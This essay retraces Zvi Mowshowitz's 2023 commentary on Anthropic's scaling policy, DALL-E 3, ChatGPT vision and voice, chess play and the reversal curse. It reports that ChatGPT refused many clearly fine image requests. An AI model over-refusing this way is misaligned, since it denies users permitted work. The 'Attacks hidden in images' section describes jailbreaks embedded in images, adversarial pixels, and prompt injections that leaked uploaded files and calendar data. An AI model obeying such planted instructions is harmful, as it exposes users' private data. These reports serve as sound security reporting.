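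He was more torn over the clause that let Anthropic dismiss an alarm as too cautious. A company under pressure could abuse it, but if nobody can cancel an alarm, he wrote, "people will try to avoid ringing it". That problem came up again in 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), by the AI governance research institute GovAI, one justification for the new version was that the old one had given Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold that triggered burdensome requirements.

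Mowshowitz shared Campos's complaint that the policies were underspecified. He argued that words like "unlikely" should have been numbers, and that without a strict definition of the feared event, a company could too easily argue its way out of its commitments. He judged the policy as if he did not trust the people applying it, because less trustworthy companies might copy it. He quoted Christiano, who was happier with the details. Christiano thought there was a well over 90% chance that the ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe, though he called the evaluations rough and wanted independent oversight of changes.

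Mowshowitz's last objection was to how Anthropic talked about the policy. He would have applauded it as a stopgap if Anthropic had also pressed for stronger action, but he thought the company had instead made people who asked for more sound unreasonable. He was therefore pleased when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the British summit that such policies were a prototype for regulation and not a substitute for it.

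### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic later fulfilled part of this promise. In March 2025, according to Anthropic's own history of the policy, version 2.1 named abilities that would call for more than ASL-3 safeguards, such as fully automating entry-level AI research or substantially helping a moderately resourced state to develop weapons. Version 2.2 followed on 14 May, the same month Anthropic activated ASL-3, and widened the range of insiders that ASL-3 security did not have to protect against. The main promise remained, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens by describing a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

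Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, gave that up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will publish goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grade its own progress, but it does not treat the goals as hard commitments. It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its models, their safeguards and the remaining danger, which outside reviewers will examine in some circumstances.

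Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological risk, so it could no longer argue strongly that the danger was low, but even a long laboratory trial had not shown that it was high. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest security standards alone. RAND, a research institute, had described protection against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 so that it was easy to satisfy, but thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

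The ambiguity partly supports Mowshowitz's 2023 complaint, although clearer wording would not have settled what the laboratory results meant. Anthropic also cited competition. According to GovAI's summary, it argued that if it stopped while others continued, less responsible companies might take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Mowshowitz had feared this race when Amazon invested, though Anthropic blamed its rivals rather than its investors.

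Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, took significant responsibility for the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) accepted that Anthropic was to blame for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. He also wrote that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a generous description of version 1.0, in which Anthropic allowed for loosening the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In a footnote on how to measure risk, Anthropic took the opposite position on ordinary competitors, writing that their dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too.

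Mowshowitz replied on 1 April in "A Matter of Trust". He thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had broken the old rules in practice, and agreed that nobody should keep a promise to pause if pausing made no sense. But he argued that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it would make later agreements harder between companies and with governments. On his reading, version 2 had let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival crossed a dangerous threshold first, whereas version 3.0 let Anthropic cross first unless its rivals had agreed not to. Karnofsky had treated the angry reaction as another reason to avoid binding promises, but Mowshowitz answered that only the prospect of such anger had ever enforced them.

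Mowshowitz concluded that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". This goes a little too far, because version 3.0 obliges Anthropic to report on its models, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has more than 70 pages on misalignment alone. But he is right that Anthropic had replaced a duty to stop with a much weaker duty to describe the danger. The policy reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. It has the same main parts, including an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and the August report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

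In the same post Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost to itself. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He wrote in the announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". In early December it was too soon to call the pause extended. It also applied to releases, not training, and Mowshowitz had thought even version 1.0 of the policy was strong on releases.

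## DALL-E 3 and ChatGPT's vision and voice

OpenAI announced DALL-E 3 on 20 September 2023. Five days later it announced that ChatGPT would accept images and speak. Mowshowitz covered each within days, before most subscribers had access to either, so he based his assessments in #30 and #31 on samples and promised features.

OpenAI planned to give subscribers DALL-E 3 in early October. It reached ChatGPT Plus and Enterprise customers on 19 October, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI integrates its latest image generator DALL-E 3 into ChatGPT app* (2023). Platformer's *How to see the future using DALL-E 3* mentions a free version through Microsoft's Bing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) promised image input and voice to the same customers within two weeks. But Mishra (2023), in *A-EYE*, describes image input appearing in a paid account on 14 October, 19 days after the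 announcement.

OpenAI finished training the model behind ChatGPT's new vision feature, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, in 2022 and gave some users early access to it in March 2023, according to the company's safety report, the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). The voice feature used separate programs in sequence. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, turned the user's words into text, ChatGPT answered in text, and a new text-to-speech model read the answer in one of five voices, which OpenAI had made with professional actors.

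### How DALL-E 3 gets its prompt

Willison (2023) points out in *Now add a walrus* that people prompt DALL-E 3 indirectly. They tell ChatGPT what they want, and GPT-4 writes the description that the image model uses.

The training data explains this arrangement. An image generator learns from pictures paired with text, and much of that text on the web is useless. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues show a photograph of a bathtub whose caption named a plumbing website and asked whether somebody had finished. They thought captions like this were why image models ignored parts of a request, so they built a model to write captions and fine-tuned it on long descriptions of an image's background, style, colours and any text in it. Its caption for the bathtub mentions the wooden wall, three hanging lights and a potted plant.

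To test the idea, OpenAI trained otherwise identical image models on the original captions and on synthetic ones. It then measured how well each image matched its caption using CLIP, a program that converts both into lists of numbers and compares them. The models trained on synthetic captions scored slightly better on human captions and much better on long, detailed ones. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used 95% synthetic captions. It kept 5% from humans so that the model would not depend on the captioner's habits, such as starting every caption with "a".

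A model trained on long descriptions does worse with short requests, so GPT-4 lengthens them. When a user asks for a bird scaring a scarecrow, GPT-4 writes a paragraph about a huge bird swooping over a sunlit field towards a scarecrow in tattered clothes.

OpenAI also enforces some of its rules at this stage. In an example from OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a user asked for Kim Jong-un playing a ukulele on a beach in Hawaii, and ChatGPT replaced his name with "a political leader". ChatGPT also specifies a wider range of people when the user hasn't described them, because DALL-E 3 otherwise drew mostly young white women. Early versions overdid this, and ChatGPT added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a scene of tiny potato kings and their potato subjects.

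### Mowshowitz on the image generator

Mowshowitz was most excited that people could ask DALL-E 3 for what they wanted in ordinary language and get something close to it. His rule of thumb for earlier models was that you could have one thing of each kind in a picture, but getting two of the same kind took luck. He thought the samples were gorgeous, but warned that they were "highly hand picked" and that nobody could be sure until the product came out.

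He was right about the samples, as Betker and colleagues note that some of their pictures are the best of four attempts. Their measurements also support him on the main advance. On DrawBench, a collection of awkward requests, DALL-E 3 drew the right thing 70.4% of the time, compared with 46.9% for Stable Diffusion XL, a leading open-weight image model. When GPT-4 lengthened the requests, the figures rose to 81.0% and 51.1%. OpenAI's own GPT-4V judged the results, which is a reason for some caution, but the gap is large. The gap was much smaller on a test of whether objects had the right shape, at 67.5% against 61.9%.

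Mowshowitz called OpenAI's refusal to generate adult content or pictures of named public figures no fun, though he found its reasons understandable. He also expected DALL-E 3 to produce only a few images at a time and to lack support for the small add-on files that teach open models a new style or character. He thought these limits left plenty of room for rivals without them, even if the rivals' models were substantially worse.

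OpenAI tested the ban on images of public figures with 500 requests from early users that were likely to produce one. The finished system did so for about 0.7% of them. ChatGPT refused 33.8% and the image generator's own filters stopped another 29.0%, so most of the requests produced no picture. In mid-November Mowshowitz passed on reports that ChatGPT was refusing many image requests that were clearly fine.

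Artists got weaker protection. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT* says that the system declines to imitate living artists and that creators can opt their work out of training for future models. Mowshowitz noted that creators had to take that step themselves.

Mowshowitz remained "unafraid of image models". One reason for concern was that OpenAI's red-teamers had produced believable pictures of events that never happened by asking for grainy security-camera footage. In his terms, this is a mundane harm, and he expected such harms to stay manageable.

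### How long the lead lasted

Mowshowitz guessed that open models would match DALL-E 3's ability to follow complicated directions in "six months to a year", or between March and September 2024. The first serious candidate was Stable Diffusion 3. Its developer, Stability AI, reported in March 2024 that human judges preferred it to DALL-E 3 for following prompts, but in June the company released the parameters of only a smaller version, which became notorious for generating mangled human bodies. On 1 August, Black Forest Labs, founded by former Stability researchers, released two open-weight versions of its model FLUX.1. In the company's own tests, the better version beat DALL-E 3 at following prompts.

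That was a little over ten months after the forecast, so he was right if the developer's comparison of its own product with a rival's is accurate. OpenAI had made the job easier by publishing its captioning method. Stability's researchers cited the method and used synthetic captions for half of their training data.

In March 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 with image generation built into its model GPT-4o and stopped blocking pictures of adult public figures. It has since replaced that system too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes filters on the request, on any image the user supplies and on the finished picture.

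### Photographs and speech

In #31 Mowshowitz suspected that vision would matter more than voice. ChatGPT could now read handwriting, help with a broken object or a confusing remote control, and write code from a photograph of a whiteboard or a sketch of a web page. He hoped it might also end the use of PDFs.

By then OpenAI had considerable experience of such uses through Be My Eyes, an app for blind and partially sighted people. By September, 16,000 testers were asking GPT-4V for about 25,000 descriptions a day. They found it valuable, though one complained that it had "very confidently" described an item that was not on the menu. Medical experts found that it could give both right and wrong answers to the same question about a scan, and that it could confuse the patient's left and right. OpenAI concluded that the model was not fit for any medical purpose. Mowshowitz was enthusiastic about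 using it for diagnosis, but this was safe enough only for things like household appliances.

He also complained that fear of what ChatGPT might say about real people would extend the "No Fun Zone" to photographs. OpenAI had trained GPT-4V to refuse to identify people from their faces, and it refused more than 98% of the time. The testers from Be My Eyes had a better complaint. They wanted to know what the people they met looked like, as sighted people do. OpenAI was working on a way to describe faces to them without giving names. It probably could not have gone much further in 2023, because a model that names strangers for blind users would also name them for stalkers.

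Mowshowitz predicted that he would not enjoy talking to ChatGPT, though he knew many people would. He saw little point in a choice of five pleasant voices if he could not have Morgan Freeman, or Douglas Rain, who voiced the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. OpenAI limited the choice because its model could imitate a person from a few seconds of recorded speech, which would be useful to fraudsters.

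Mowshowitz was troubled by the enthusiasm for using AI as everyone's therapist. He granted the "obvious great potential", but saw no sign that enthusiasts found the idea frightening. Therapists have power over people at vulnerable moments, and strict rules normally govern their work. He wrote that it could go catastrophically wrong in obvious ways but did not describe them, so his warning has little argument to support it.

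OpenAI has since replaced its voice system more than once. The latest version, GPT-Live, used GPT-5.5 in the background when it launched. Willison had mostly stopped using the previous version because the model behind it was old and weak. An early version of GPT-Live interrupted to laugh at remarks that were not jokes.

### Attacks hidden in images

Mowshowitz had raised a more technical worry in #30, that users who can give a model images can also use them to attack it. He wrote that some of these attacks "lack any known defenses" and mentioned a widespread guess that this was why OpenAI had released GPT-4 without vision in March. Edwards's *ChatGPT update enables its AI to “see, hear, and speak”* gives privacy as the reason for the delay, which fits the attention OpenAI paid to faces. In #31, Mowshowitz asked what the plan for attacks was and answered that we would see.

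OpenAI had published part of the plan three days earlier, in the system card. The company was concerned that people would put forbidden requests into pictures to get past filters that check only typed text. It turned known attacks into screenshots and replaced words in dangerous requests with pictures, then trained the model to refuse the results. It also added software that reads any text in an image and checks it as if the user had typed it. After this training, GPT-4V refused 97.2% of requests for help with illegal acts, and the complete system refused every request in a set of screenshots.

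These defences do little against attacks that make tiny, calculated changes to an image's pixels to push the model towards a chosen answer. A person may notice nothing odd about the picture, and there is no text for the software to read. OpenAI cited research on such images in the card but reported no tests against them. It had made good progress against the attacks a casual user might try, but not against these, which Mowshowitz said nobody could stop.

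In both cases the user is the attacker, whereas in prompt injection someone else hides instructions in material that the user asks the AI to read. By mid-November 2023 a security researcher had shown that a malicious web page could make ChatGPT leak files the user had uploaded. Mowshowitz assumed that the weakness "cannot be fixed", or at least that no one knew how to fix it. He still thought it was mostly fine to offer such systems, as long as people knew the risk.

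Hiding instructions in images later proved effective. In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated pictures that look harmless at full size but reveal a command when an AI system shrinks them. It used one to extract a user's calendar data through a Google tool. That October, the browser company Brave hid commands in text too faint for people to see, and AI browsers read them from screenshots and followed them. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be completely solved. Mowshowitz's assumption has held up, and an attack can now do more damage because assistants have access to people's email and can act for them.

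### Chess and the reversal curse

The same two issues contained conflicting evidence about how much language models understand. In #30 Mowshowitz reported that GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, a cheap OpenAI model that continues a text instead of chatting, played chess at about 1800 Elo, the level of a strong club player. He suspected that OpenAI's models had always been able to play, and that using human ratings to train them as agreeable assistants had interfered with this ability. He expected sceptics to keep doubting, and advised readers to distrust anyone who declared the debate over.

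A week later he had to qualify the result. The rating and the perfect record of legal moves applied only to positions that might plausibly arise in a game. If each side began with ten random moves, the model started to suggest illegal ones. Mowshowitz attributed its success to pattern matching, which is reasonable, but the patterns must be fairly general. Most chess games reach a previously unplayed position well before they end, so a model that had only memorised games could not have earned that rating.

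He made a similar argument about noughts and crosses, which GPT-4 played badly but could solve by writing a program. He thought the program did not excuse the bad play, but that people still had to consider what the whole system could do, including its tools.

The other bad result came from *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer questions that start from B. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent (Tom Cruise's mother, for example) 79% of the time, but given the parent (Mary Lee Pfeiffer), it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time.

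That gap might only reflect what people write about on the web, so the researchers also fine-tuned models on facts about invented people. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes two groups of sentences. One group always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the other, about different people, put the description first. GPT-3 gave the right name for up to 96.7% of descriptions when asked in the order it had learned, but it scored about zero in the opposite order, where the correct name was no more likely than a random one. The models could, however, reverse a fact if the sentence was in the prompt.

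Mowshowitz called it "a very obvious error" for a model not to raise the probability of the reversed fact at all. He wrote that people too may remember a fact better in one direction, but their success in the other would not be 0%. The 0% figure fits the experiment with invented people, but GPT-4 got about a third right for the celebrities in his own example.

Gary Marcus, with whom Mowshowitz had quarrelled two weeks before, said that the finding seriously undermined large language models and that he had been pointing out this kind of failure since 1998. Mowshowitz thought the criticism had "good meat on it". He also included an explanation from Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models. Nanda was not surprised, because a model stores such facts in something like a lookup table, with an entry that leads from A to B but none from B to A. Nanda could not think of a fix. Mowshowitz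 left open how worrying the result was.

Later research supports Nanda's explanation but not his pessimism about a fix. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that a standard language model learns to predict each word from the words before it, so "A is B" trains it to produce B after A but not A after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that this failure occurs in a simplified model whose memory is a grid of numbers. Training on facts in one direction fills one block of the grid but leaves the block for the opposite direction at zero, so the right answer to the reverse question scores no higher than the wrong ones.

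Changing how models are trained helps with the reversal curse. Within two months, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps, got about 80% on a reversed task where Meta's Llama got 0%. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. They argued that more data alone would not solve the problem, because most facts are rare even on the whole internet.

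None of this necessarily gives a model the single, reversible idea of a fact that Mowshowitz expected a mind to have. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked inside models that had overcome the reversal curse and found little sign of such an idea. The models seemed to have stored "A is B" and "B is A" as two separate entries.
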